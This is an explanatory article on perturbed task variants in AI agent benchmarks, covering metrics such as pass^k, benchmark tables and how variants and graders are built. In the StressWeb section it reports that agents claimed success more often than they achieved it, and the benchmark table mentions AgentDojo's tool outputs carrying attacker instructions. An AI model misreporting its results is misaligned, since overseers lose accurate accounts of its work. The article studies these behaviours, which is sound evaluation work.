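# Perturbed tasks in agent benchmarks: how task variants are made, graded by difficulty and reported

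## Why a benchmark task is run in more than one version

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in several steps, using tools such as a calendar, a web browser or a command line, and reads the result of each step before taking the next. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, a memory and a loop to act in, is called a scaffold or harness. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with an automatic way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. A benchmark usually has only one version of each task. Perturbed task generation makes controlled changes to such a task, called the seed task. Each change is a perturbation, and each changed version is a variant, which the agent attempts like any other task. The aim is to see how much of the agent's success on the seed task carries over to the variants.

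### One task and one variant of it

An agent task has four parts: a request in ordinary language, a starting state, a set of tools and a grader, which Gupta (2025) calls a verifier in *ReliabilityBench*. The grader is the program or model that decides whether a run succeeded. Gupta defines it as a function that compares the state before and after the agent acts and returns 1 or 0.

One of Gupta's sample tasks asks the agent to "Book a meeting about 'Review' on 2026-01-01 at 09:00." The calendar starts empty, and the agent has four tools, which book a meeting, cancel a meeting, show a single day and list a range of dates. The run succeeds if the calendar ends up with a "Review" entry at the requested date and time.

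In a clean run, meaning an attempt at the seed task, the agent might look up 1 January, get an empty list back, call the booking function with the date, time and topic, and tell the user that the meeting is in the calendar. The grader ignores the message, checks the calendar, finds the entry and records a success.

A perturbed run changes only the request: "Please put Review in my calendar for 9 a.m. on 1 January 2026. The projector is out of order that week." A human assistant would make the same entry as before, but the agent now has to ignore the remark about the projector and convert "9 a.m." to the form the calendar uses. The seed task required neither. In Gupta's specification, the booking function accepts the time as free text, and its description gives no format. The seed request contains the date and time in exactly the form of the expected calendar entry, so an agent could pass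 by copying them. On the variant, copying produces an entry under "9 a.m.", and a grader that looks under "09:00" finds nothing.

That failure may be the fault of the agent or of a badly documented tool, but someone who ran only the seed task would have had no reason to ask which.

### What a single score leaves open

A score on one version of a task cannot show whether an agent has the skill being tested or depends on details of that version. An agent that passes a seed task about booking meetings may be able to book them only when the request uses the calendar's own notation. Wording is the most obvious of these details, but an agent may also pick the right spreadsheet because the benchmark's author gave the file a tidy name, or the right function because the tool description repeats a word from the request. These cues may be missing in real use, where people write hurried requests and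 keep several files called "budget", and companies write their own tool descriptions.

A single requirement can determine most of a task's results. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday assistant tasks. One task asks for a restaurant that every guest at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at, and the answer must also name the files that settled the budget and the timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, because 331 failed only the file-naming requirement. The 28.6% pass rate therefore mostly reflects that requirement and greatly understates how often the models chose the right restaurant. The scaffold also made a difference. With the model GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in the Codex scaffold failed only on file-naming, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

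Koc and colleagues found that a pass rate can depend on a detail that has little to do with what the task is nominally about. They did not vary the request, so their figures do not show how rewording it would affect the score.

### Consistency, robustness and coverage

People often confuse three ways to get more evidence than one run of one task provides. Running the same task again measures consistency, changing the task while keeping its goal measures robustness, and writing new tasks with other goals widens coverage. For the calendar agent, these would mean sending the original request five times, sending five rewordings of it, and adding tasks about cancelled meetings and double bookings.

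Consistency has the best-established measures. Suppose the agent gets the booking right in four of five runs of the seed task. The chance that a single run succeeds, written pass@1, is then 4/5, or 80%. A user who relies on the agent every day cares more about the chance that it succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for this, defined as the chance that all of k runs of the same task succeed. With n runs and c successes, the estimate for each task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k runs from the successes divided by the number of ways to pick k from all the runs. The estimates are then averaged over tasks. In the booking example, the five runs contain 10 pairs, and 6 of them consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. They also contain 10 sets of three, and 4 of them consist of three successes, so pass^3 is 40%.

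A similar-looking metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It rises with k, while pass^k falls. In the example, pass@2 is 100% because any two runs include a success.

An average success rate doesn't show how much success varies between tasks. Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single run and about 25% on all of eight runs. If every task had had an independent 61% chance of success on each run, the model would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times. It must have solved some of the tasks almost always and others seldom or never.

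Current models score higher but show the same pattern. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one attempt in 75.1% of sets of three, and all three in 48.8%. The difference means that in about 26% of sets, the model passed some attempts and failed others on the same task, with the same scaffold and effort setting.

An agent's robustness to changes in a task is hard to measure without knowing how consistent it is across repeated runs of the same version. If a calendar agent fails one run in five on the seed task, a single failure on the reworded request does not show that the rewording caused it. Distinguishing an effect of the rewording from random variation between runs requires repeated runs of both versions.

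The distinction between repeating a task and perturbing it is also less sharp in practice. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer from a hidden instruction and phrases things differently from one run to the next. Repeating a task therefore varies the wording a little, which Yao and colleagues consider an advantage of the measure. But nobody chooses this variation or records how large it was, as they would with a perturbation, so a low pass^8 doesn't show whether the agent failed because of the customer's phrasing or the agent's own randomness.

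Coverage is separate from consistency and robustness. For ShellBench, Koc and colleagues grouped more than 10 million real user requests into clusters, kept 233 coherent ones and used these as the starting points for tasks, which is good reason to think the tasks resemble what people ask for. ShellBench also provides some evidence about consistency, because it makes three attempts per setting. It provides little evidence about robustness, because its comparisons change the model, the scaffold and the effort setting but not the task.

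### Where the idea comes from

Software testers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. For many programs, nobody has an independent way of knowing the right output. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) calls this the test oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever determines the correct output for a given input. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way around it. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two points in a large road network. Its answer is nearly impossible to check by hand, but if all the roads run both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. A tester can run the program once in each direction, and if the two distances differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester still does not know the true distance.

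Rules like this, called metamorphic relations, specify how the output should change, if at all, when the input changes in a known way. One relation is seldom enough. For example, a program that returned 34 for every pair of points would be useless but would still pass the swap test. Chen and colleagues offer a second relation that would catch this error: the distance from A to a stop on the route plus the distance from that stop to B must equal the total distance from A to B.

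Two points in the 1998 paper apply directly to agents. Chen and colleagues observed that testers tend to drop a test once the program has passed it, whereas their method uses passed tests to look for errors those tests missed. They also warned that a relation holds only if the specific problem guarantees it. Swapping a route's endpoints is not a valid test in a network with one-way streets, and a rewording that looks harmless can change what the agent is being asked to do.

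Ribeiro and colleagues brought this kind of testing to language processing in 2020 with CheckList, which, as Gupta summarises it, uses templates to encode changes that should not change a model's output. For instance, if one city replaces another in a complaint about a delayed flight, a sentiment classifier should still class the text as a complaint. Later researchers varied the questions they gave large language models in similar ways. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues used templates to generate new versions of school arithmetic problems with different names and numbers, so that the right answer changed in a way they could compute.

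Humanity's First Exam is a current example that involves no agents. Google DeepMind released it on 24 November 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives the exam's aim as measuring whether models solve simple tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. It has 544 prompts in families of four, each family built from one seed prompt. A typical prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

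*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) on family pass^4, which credits a model only for consistent success within a family.

Much of that fall would occur even if no variant were harder than the rest, because four independent answers at 97% each would all be right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only seed prompts that at least one of five models in a trial panel had failed, so the results do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The benchmark does show that a model can score close to perfect on single answers and still get at least one wrong in a fair share of families. Its prompts are single questions without tools, because Kelly and colleagues wanted the results to reflect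 the model and not the software around it.

### Success as an end state

Two correct agent runs of the calendar task may share hardly a sentence, and one may check the day first while the other books straight away. Gupta therefore defines the relation over end states instead of text. A request and its rewording form a pair if both should leave the calendar in the same state. The seed task's grader can then score every variant that keeps the goal, so scoring variants takes little extra work.

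Grading a task by the final state of the database works only if the task has one correct end state. Yao and colleagues therefore had to write the hidden customer instructions in τ-bench carefully. If an instruction leaves out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer may name a different one on each run, and the final database will differ even if the agent makes no mistakes. To find such gaps, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with an earlier model and inspected the tasks with low success rates.

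An agent can also reach the correct end state after acting wrongly. If a shop's policy requires the customer to confirm a return, an agent that processes the return without asking breaks the policy but still leaves the database correct.

Some tasks end in a report or a recommendation, which a simple comparison can't check, so a language model often judges them. This adds more variation to the results. The judge in ShellBench agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of 278 individual decisions. When Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged submissions graded several times, six received both passing and failing verdicts.

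The benchmarks below supply many of the seed tasks that researchers perturb. The task counts are those that Koc and colleagues give.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Serve a simulated retail or airline customer under a written policy (165 tasks) | The final database matches the goal state, and the replies contain any required facts |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web browsing, files or several steps of reasoning (466) | A short answer matches the reference |
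| APEX-Agents | Do banking, consulting and legal work in large collections of files (480) | A model judge finds that the work meets a rubric |
| Toolathlon | Carry out long jobs that span several everyday software applications | A script written for the task checks the result |
| AgentDojo | Handle banking, travel, workspace and messaging tasks while tool outputs may carry an attacker's instructions (97) | The agent finishes the user's task and does not follow the attacker |
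| Cybench | Solve security exercises taken from hacking competitions | The agent recovers a hidden string, the "flag" |
| InterCode | Write and run code step by step, with the output of each command returned to it | The result matches a reference or, in its security tasks, the agent finds the flag |
| OSWorld | Operate a real desktop environment (369) | A script written for the task checks the result |
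| SWE-bench | Fix real issues reported in open-source software projects | The project's tests pass after the change |

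## Which parts of a task can be changed

Besides the user's request, an agent may start with a written policy, a record of an earlier conversation and a list of tools with their descriptions. As it works, it also reads what the tools return and sees the current state of a calendar, a folder or a web page. A perturbation can change any of these. The part it changes is called the perturbation target, and what a tester can learn from a failure depends on the target.

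Suppose a tester rewords the request to the calendar agent, shortens the description of the booking tool and adds another meeting at 9 a.m., all in one variant. If the agent fails, the tester can't tell which change caused the failure, or what to repair. Three variants with one change each would show whether the agent has trouble reading requests, has trouble with tool documentation, or tends to book without checking the calendar.

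The choice of which parts to change also limits what a tester can find. If a sweep (a planned set of runs over several perturbations) contains only reworded requests, the tester cannot discover from it that an agent gives up when a tool times out.

### An edit for each target

The simplest edits to a request damage the text but keep the information. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) changes "Find the type of gene mutation" to "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" and leaves the identifier that follows intact. Typos like these test whether the agent can read a messy request. Other edits remove a needed fact to test whether the agent notices that it is missing. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding request that no longer states how long the program should keep cached data.

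A task's written procedures and policies, which describe how the agent should do the job, can be changed. In the same coding example, a rule to test code before merging it becomes a rule to merge it before testing. This puts an agent that follows its instructions faithfully at a disadvantage, unless it recognises that the rule makes no sense.

A task variant can change the context carried over from earlier, which includes past conversation, summaries and saved memories. An edit might drop an error message the agent needs for its diagnosis, or attribute a setting to the wrong part of the program. The current request stays the same, so a failure points to how the agent uses its history.

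A task variant can change a tool's description or its output. The agent has the description before it acts, and an edit can make it wrong, for instance by listing a tool as "search-code" when the server accepts only "search_code". Output can be changed during the run, as when Zhou and colleagues replaced the result of an agent's first call with a message that the service had received too many requests. An agent can often test a doubtful description by trying the tool, but a tool's output may be the agent's only evidence about the outside world.

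The last part that can be changed is the environment. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses websites on which some buttons respond only to a double click. This changes the effect of an action but leaves the request and the tools the same. In one version of the test, the page also looks the same.

### Four targets crossed with three types of defect

Xu and colleagues covered four of these targets: the request, procedures, carried-over context and tool descriptions. They combined each with three types of defect, in which information is missing, redundant (true but irrelevant) or incorrect. This gives 12 families, and the table shows their example of each, all set in one coding task.

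| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Remove how long to keep cached data | Add an earlier, unrelated deployment request | Name the release branch instead of the main branch |
| Procedures | Omit a condition for approval | Keep an obsolete review process beside the current one | Say "merge before test" |
| Carried-over context | Drop the earlier error message | Add discussion of an unrelated project | Attribute a setting to the wrong module |
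| Tool descriptions | Hide a required argument | List duplicate names for one operation | Advertise a name that the server does not recognise |

Some of these examples are harsher than the variants the agents faced. The prompt for incorrect information limited the change to a realistic slip in spelling, naming or configuration that the agent could recover from, and excluded changes to numbers, dates and identities. Naming a different branch seems to break that rule. The scores for incorrect information therefore mainly measure how agents handle misspelt names, wrong conventions and misleading pointers, rather than false facts about the task.

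The procedure and context families need similar care because their edits can add text that the original task lacked. APEX-Agents, one of the two benchmarks, has no conversation history, so a language model invented a plausible earlier conversation and then damaged it, and the software placed the result above the instruction. Procedure edits also add text to the instruction, as a rough plan or a note. Where the original task had no such text, some of the drop in performance may come from the extra reading rather than the defect. Running the task with the invented text undamaged would separate the effect of the extra reading from that of the defect.

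Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents and 25 from Toolathlon, using one variant of each task per family. Each model made 25 clean runs and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark, all in the Codex CLI scaffold. The relative drop in the next table is the clean score minus the perturbed score, divided by the clean score. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while a Toolathlon run either passes or fails.

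| Model | APEX-Agents: clean, perturbed | Relative drop | Toolathlon: clean, perturbed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5, 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0, 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0, 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0, 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0, 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0, 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0, 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0, 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0, 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0, 23.0 | 28.1% |
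| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0, 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0, 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0, 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0, 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0, 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0, 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0, 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0, 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0, 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0, 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3, 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0, 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model lost ground on both benchmarks, so the general direction is fairly secure. The order of the models is much less so. Each clean score rests on a single run of 25 tasks, and on Toolathlon a clean score of 12.0 or 16.0 means three or four passes. One more or one fewer would change the relative drop considerably. Kimi-K3 looks the most robust model on APEX-Agents, but it also has the lowest clean score there, 28 points below the older Kimi-K2.6. An unusually poor set of clean runs would make its drop look small. (GPT-5.6-Sol's 34.0% on Toolathlon is odd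 in another way, because one pass-or-fail run on each of 25 tasks can produce only multiples of 4%.)

### Which target did the most damage

Scores for each family were available for five of the models on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from banking, consulting and law, changes to procedures hurt these models most, and redundant information was the most harmful type of defect. Several families did similar damage, with incorrect procedures doing slightly more than the others. On Toolathlon, which has long jobs across everyday software, changes to the request hurt most, and missing information was the most harmful type. Nearly all of this came from one family, in which the request lacked something the agent needed and a simulated user would supply it if the agent asked.

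A tester who ran only the APEX-Agents sweep might have focused on improving how agents handle procedures, which would have helped little on Toolathlon.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the target matters more than the type. They compared families in pairs to see whether a model that did worse on a task under one family also did worse on it under the other. The average rank correlation was 0.45 for families with the same target, 0.37 for families with the same type and 0.39 for families that shared neither. The 0.08 gap between target and type has a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.15. This is weak support, drawn from 75 combinations of a model and a task. The results also suggest that sharing a type adds nothing, since pairs with the same type were no more alike than pairs that shared neither.

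General capability predicted robustness poorly. Xu and colleagues measured capability with an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. More capable models tended to lose less performance, and the top three lost on average less than half as much as the others. But with only ten models, the association was not statistically significant on either benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, yet their relative drops on APEX-Agents were 4.4% and 46.6%. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were also almost unrelated, which could reflect real differences between the environments or noise from the small number of clean runs.

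A perturbation can make an agent use more tokens even when it succeeds. For Hunyuan-3-High, the average number of tokens in a successful run rose by 73% under perturbation, and successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The model is made by Tencent, where some of the authors work. The median successful run used about as many tokens as it did without perturbation, and the rise in the average came from a few runs in which the agent kept repeating itself. Successful runs used the most tokens when tool descriptions were incorrect.

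### What the agents did when the input was wrong

Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a variant after passing the clean task. In 27 of them, the agent's written reasoning showed no doubt about any value, conclusion or answer. In two, it showed a passing doubt. In the remaining run, the agent stated a problem clearly but then stopped without asking the user or checking the source. The agent never suspected that its instructions, context or tools might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the end.

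In one APEX-Agents task, for example, the agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add for the buyer. The formula is (X − Y) × Z, where X is the ratio at which the market values the buyer's earnings, Y is the ratio paid for the target company, and Z is the target's earnings. With X at 17.1, Y at 4.5 and Z at $466 million, the answer is $5,871.6 million. The variant removed X from a plan in the earlier conversation, but X still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price. The request also mentioned the buyer's ratio, but the agent dismissed that phrase as irrelevant.

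Xu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4-Flash for their audit because its score dropped sharply on APEX-Agents, but only 10 of the 30 audited failures come from that benchmark. If APEX-Agents runs simply passed or failed, a clean score of 88% would mean 22 passed tasks, which have 264 variants. A perturbed score of 47% would mean 141 passes, so at least 123 variants would have turned a success into a failure. The same calculation for Toolathlon gives at least 20, which matches the number in the audit. Partial credit may explain why the audit has so few APEX-Agents failures, if many runs lost marks without counting as failures. The audit may also have used a filter that its description omits. Either way, the 30 runs are better evidence about Toolathlon than about the 41-point drop on APEX-Agents that prompted the audit.

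The audit also cannot show whether doubt helps agents, because it includes only failures. An agent that became suspicious, checked the source and recovered would not appear in it.

### Dividing the task as a decision process

Zhou and colleagues started from a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. The agent receives observations, chooses from a set of actions, and gets a reward that depends on what it does. A transition rule determines how each action changes the state. AgentRobustBench has 22 perturbation types, sorted under four of these elements.

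One of the four observation types adds typos to the request, and the other three paraphrase the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions. Six action types add tools the agent should not choose. Five add a second tool with the same name as the right one, and the sixth adds related tools that do something else. Six reward types add misleading information about a tool's cost or speed. Six transition types return an error, such as a timeout or an unreadable reply, when the agent first calls a tool.

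Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report or a published study for each type. The duplicate names, for example, come from a case where OpenAI's agent software froze when two servers registered the same tool name. They acknowledge that the evidence for four of the types is looser.

They applied the types to 199 single-turn tasks, which produced 3,522 variants, and tested 21 models. Observation changes lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points for every model, which is within the margin of error for most comparisons of this size. Action changes mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, transition changes by around 30 and reward changes by around 40. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 70.9% on the clean tasks and lost 4.9 points to observation changes, 15.7 to action changes, 27.6 to transition changes and 32.6 to reward changes. Larger models did not reliably lose less. In the LoopTool family,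 the 32-billion-parameter model lost 50.9 points to reward changes, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 42.9. Most of the 21 models are small open ones, and o4-mini dates from 2025, so the sizes of these drops may not apply to current leading models.

The category with the largest drop is called "reward", which is misleading. In a decision process, the reward is the score for acting well, but these variants leave the scoring rule unchanged. They change the text from which an agent chooses a tool, often in several places at once. In one example, the request gains the sentence "Please use a cost-effective option" and the tool list gains a near-copy of the right tool. Other variants also abbreviate the right tool's name, so that the expected answer changes from "mutation_type.find" to "mut_type.find", and these caused the largest drops within the category. When a variant combines these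 changes, a 40-point drop does not show whether the extra instruction, the near-copy or the new name caused it.

The transition variants are better suited to diagnosis because the request and tool list stay fixed and the error always occurs at the first call. AgentPerturb has no equivalent variants, since it changes what agents read about their tools but never what the tools return. However, the transition variants' scoring rule, which gives an agent credit only if it makes the correct call again, is debatable. For one model with 3 billion parameters, 47% of the 808 failures were replies without a second call, in which the model often told the user that the tool had failed and suggested trying later. Such a reply gives up too soon after a timeout, but it may be sensible after a message that the agent's credentials are invalid.

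### Dividing by who introduces the error

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division into user noise and tool noise. User noise covers ambiguous, contradictory or padded requests, as well as users who drift off topic or probe the agent's limits. Tool noise covers calls that fail and results that are incomplete, false, misleading or padded. Because a user may speak several times during a task, user noise can build up, for instance when a second message contradicts the first. Single-turn tasks like those in AgentRobustBench cannot test this buildup.

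Wang and colleagues tested 24 models on samples from two benchmarks that involve conversation with a user, τ²-bench (customer service) and VitaBench, and from two sets of search questions. Each model attempted each task four times. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. They conclude that agents are substantially more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, and suggest that a model can often use its knowledge of language to repair a garbled request but cannot guess what a broken tool would have returned.

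Their scores support this conclusion for τ²-bench but only weakly for VitaBench. Averaged over every model configuration they list, the τ²-bench success rate falls from 0.64 to 0.42 with tool noise and to 0.56 with user noise. The VitaBench average falls from 0.41 to 0.32 with tool noise and to 0.33 with user noise. The search questions have no simulated user, so the two kinds of noise can't be compared there.

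The breakdown by subtype is probably more useful to someone repairing an agent. Among types of tool noise, failed calls did the most damage and incomplete results did much less. Among types of user noise, contradictory instructions hurt most, while ambiguous ones had only a small effect. Wang and colleagues also varied when the noise arrived. In all four model families they examined for this, noise in the middle of a run hurt more than noise near the beginning or end. AgentRobustBench would not show this difference because its errors always come at the first call.

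Wang and colleagues tuned the instructions for generating the noise to harm one strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The performance drops therefore show how agents cope with difficult noise, which may be harsher than the noise in typical real use.

### Dividing by stage of interaction

Bai and colleagues changed the website but kept the request the same. They divided each step on a web page into three stages: seeing the page, choosing an action and having that action take effect. They built two perturbations for each stage and tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten specially built sites. Averaged here over the models, the share of checkpoints passed on the unperturbed sites was about 54%.

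| Stage | What changes on the site | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the page | Decoy elements and fragmented text in the page's code | 49.8% |
| Seeing the page | Rotated, shifted or resized elements | 45.8% |
| Choosing an action | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Choosing an action | Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26.2% |
| Action taking effect | Clicks and text entry fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.1% |
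| Action taking effect | Pop-up windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |

The two double-click versions differ only in whether a notice on the page states the rule. Adding the notice recovered about 5 of the 28 points lost, so most of the loss must come from something other than the difficulty of discovering the rule. The agents may have overlooked the notice, read it but clicked once out of habit, or had trouble issuing a double click through the software that controlled the browser.

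The agents' behaviour suggests that habit played a large part. In 96% of runs under either double-click rule, the agent performed the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% of runs on the clean sites. The longest streak was 92 identical actions. Agents also claimed success more often than they achieved it, up to 5.3 times as often when the rules had changed.

Graduate students in computer science passed every checkpoint in every version, which is good evidence that the altered sites remained usable. They needed 7.0 steps on the clean sites and 10.3 when actions failed at random. Repeating each failed action until it worked would take about 7.0 / 0.65, or 10.8 steps, so the students seem to have done little more than retry failed actions.

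Neither AgentPerturb nor AgentNoiseBench could have exposed the double-click problem. The request and the tool descriptions were correct, and the click did less than expected without producing an error message.

### Why results for the same target differ

The benchmarks overlap less than their descriptions suggest. Each covers some targets and leaves others untouched.

| Target | AgentPerturb | AgentRobustBench | AgentNoiseBench | StressWeb |
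|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Missing, redundant or misspelt content | Typos, paraphrases | Ambiguity, contradiction, padding, drift | None |
| Procedures and policies | Missing, redundant or incorrect content | None | None | None |
| Earlier context | Missing, redundant or incorrect content | None | None | None |
| Tool descriptions | Missing, redundant or incorrect content | Paraphrases, lookalike tools, misleading cost and speed | None | None |
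| Tool outputs | None | An error on the first call | Failed, partial, false or padded results | None |
| Environment | None | None | None | Layout, page code, click rules, failed actions, pop-ups |

Results differ even among benchmarks that change the same part of a task. Changes to the request were nearly harmless in AgentRobustBench, moderately harmful in AgentNoiseBench and the most harmful of all changes on AgentPerturb's Toolathlon tasks. The benchmarks also use different models and tasks, but the type of edit is a likelier explanation. A typo or a paraphrase leaves the agent with everything it needs, whereas a contradiction forces it to decide which instruction to follow, and a deleted fact has to be found elsewhere. Describing an agent as sensitive to changes in the request is therefore not very informative unless the type of change is given, which weakens the claim that the target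 matters more than the type.

Edits that preserve a task's meaning can differ in how often they change an agent's answer. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared rewording (paraphrases and synonyms) with changes in presentation, including a new order, a new layout and an added irrelevant sentence. They ran ten models on mathematics problems and questions that draw on several documents, and counted how often the final answer differed from the agent's answer to the original task. After they matched the two groups for edit size, rewording changed the answer more often than changes in presentation did, by 19.7 percentage points.

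That gap is larger than the drops of less than 5 points in AgentRobustBench, but the two measure different things. A change from one wrong answer to another counts as inconsistency but doesn't change accuracy. The gap also fell to 11.1 points when Zhang and Guo left out the Qwen models they tested. A small Qwen model had written the rewordings and another had checked them, so some may have altered the question. None of these tasks required the agent to change anything in an outside system, where misreading a request can lead to a wrong booking.

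## How variants are produced

A task variant usually needs a starting state that the software can load and a grader that checks for the right result, as well as new text. Once a tester has decided which part of a task to change, there are five main ways to produce the variant: applying fixed rewriting rules, filling in templates, asking a language model for an edit, changing the environment with a program, or inserting faults while the agent runs.

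### Fixed rewriting rules

A rewriting rule turns a seed task into a variant by a mechanical operation, such as replacing one string with another. For the calendar task, one rule could convert 24-hour times, so that "09:00" becomes "9 a.m.", and another could rename the booking tool "svc_17". A rule gives the same result every time, and once someone has written it, applying it to a thousand tasks takes almost no effort. The seed task's grader usually still works on the variant.

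Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) built the whole of *ToolRobustBench* this way. They wrote 40 simulated tools, including calendar tools, that always return the same output for the same input. They used a language model to help vary the phrasing of the requests and ordinary code for everything else. In the main experiment, they applied 14 kinds of change, each at three strengths, to 48 seed tasks and tested seven models on the resulting 2,016 variants.

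A rule takes no account of meaning, so it can make a task unsolvable without anyone noticing. One of the 14 changes deletes evidence from a tool's output. A human annotator examined 60 variants made this way and could recover at least part of the answer from the output in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium ones and 7 of 20 heavy ones. The seven models between them solved only one of the 48 heavy variants. Zheng and colleagues conclude that unrecoverable tasks do not explain the failures. That is reasonable for the light variants, but in most of the heavy ones examined, the annotator could not recover any part of the answer.

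### Templates with changeable values

A template is a task with gaps in it, such as "Book a meeting about {topic} on {date} at {time}". A generator picks the values, writes them into the request and puts the same values into the grader. One template can therefore produce thousands of variants, each with a known right answer. Most of the work is in writing the template and the rules that keep its values sensible. Without such rules, the generator might produce a request for a meeting on 31 February or at an hour that is already taken.

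Variants from one template also resemble each other. If the calendar template always gives the date and time in the calendar's notation, none of its variants will reveal that an agent is merely copying them.

In *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used templates to vary the amount of data in smartphone tasks. In their benchmark, DataScope, an agent must process every entry that meets a condition and leave similar entries (decoys) alone. Each of the 32 handmade templates is filled at three levels, giving 96 tasks. From the first level to the third, the number of decoys per correct entry rises from 1.39 to 3.22, while the operations stay the same.

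For each template, one program writes the data into the apps' storage and another grades the result. A language model wrote the graders, and Liu and colleagues tested each one on prepared end states with known scores, including some in which an agent had missed an entry or altered a decoy. They corrected by hand any grader that gave a wrong score. The generator also needs checking, since when a model filled in a separate set of 120 templates for training, roughly 100 of the about 1,200 tasks it produced were unreachable, malformed or otherwise invalid.

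### Edits written by a language model

A language model can make changes that nobody has written a rule for. The tester gives the model a seed task and describes the kind of change they want, and the model writes a new version. Xu and colleagues used an automated pipeline of this kind to produce their AgentPerturb variants.

A model asked to add an irrelevant detail to the calendar request might add the remark about the broken projector. It might also write "Set up the Review with Dana for 9 a.m. on 1 January 2026." This sounds just as natural, but it adds a guest, and none of the agent's four tools can invite anyone. Reading variants closely enough to catch such changes takes much more work than generating them.

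A second model can do some of that reading. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded 30 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot into 200. One model changed the objects on the table but kept the goal and the measure of success. Another judged whether the new task was feasible and, if not, returned comments for revision, for up to three rounds. Some edits blocked the original solution and supplied objects for a different one. Others added a trap, such as a board that looks like a rigid lever but is made of soft material. A fixed rule could hardly produce such traps, because which objects look useful depends on the task.

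### How the grader limits the choice

A variant is useless if its grader still expects the old answer. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with OSWorld's desktop tasks in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*. They wanted to turn recurring computer jobs into reusable programs, so they developed the programs on variants and kept the original tasks for the final test, which reverses the usual roles.

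For each task, a language model received the instruction, the setup and the grading script. It decided whether the task allowed each of two kinds of variant, then proposed up to three of each allowed kind. A starting-state variant keeps the instruction but changes the state in which the task begins, for example with the document closed or a dialog box in the way. A parameter variant changes a value in the instruction, such as a date or a file name, and the matching value in the grading script.

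| Stage | Changed starting state | Changed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in OSWorld | 369 | 369 |
| Tasks left after a filter for infeasible ones | 332 | 332 |
| Tasks that allow this kind of variant | 332 | 93 |
| Families kept in the end | 35 | 40 |

Parameter changes were impossible for 239 tasks. In 161 of these, the grading script compares the agent's work with a finished reference file that Suh and colleagues could not regenerate. The calendar task would have the same problem if its grader compared the final calendar with a saved copy, because every correct booking would fail once the meeting moved to 2 January. A grader that looks for an entry with a given topic, date and time would need only its date changed. An automatic check rejected any parameter variant whose script still compared changed output with the original file.

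Changing the starting state avoids this difficulty because the correct result stays the same. The setup is less dependable, though, because a general-purpose agent prepares the desktop and can make mistakes. It follows an instruction, for example to close the spreadsheet and leave the file manager open.

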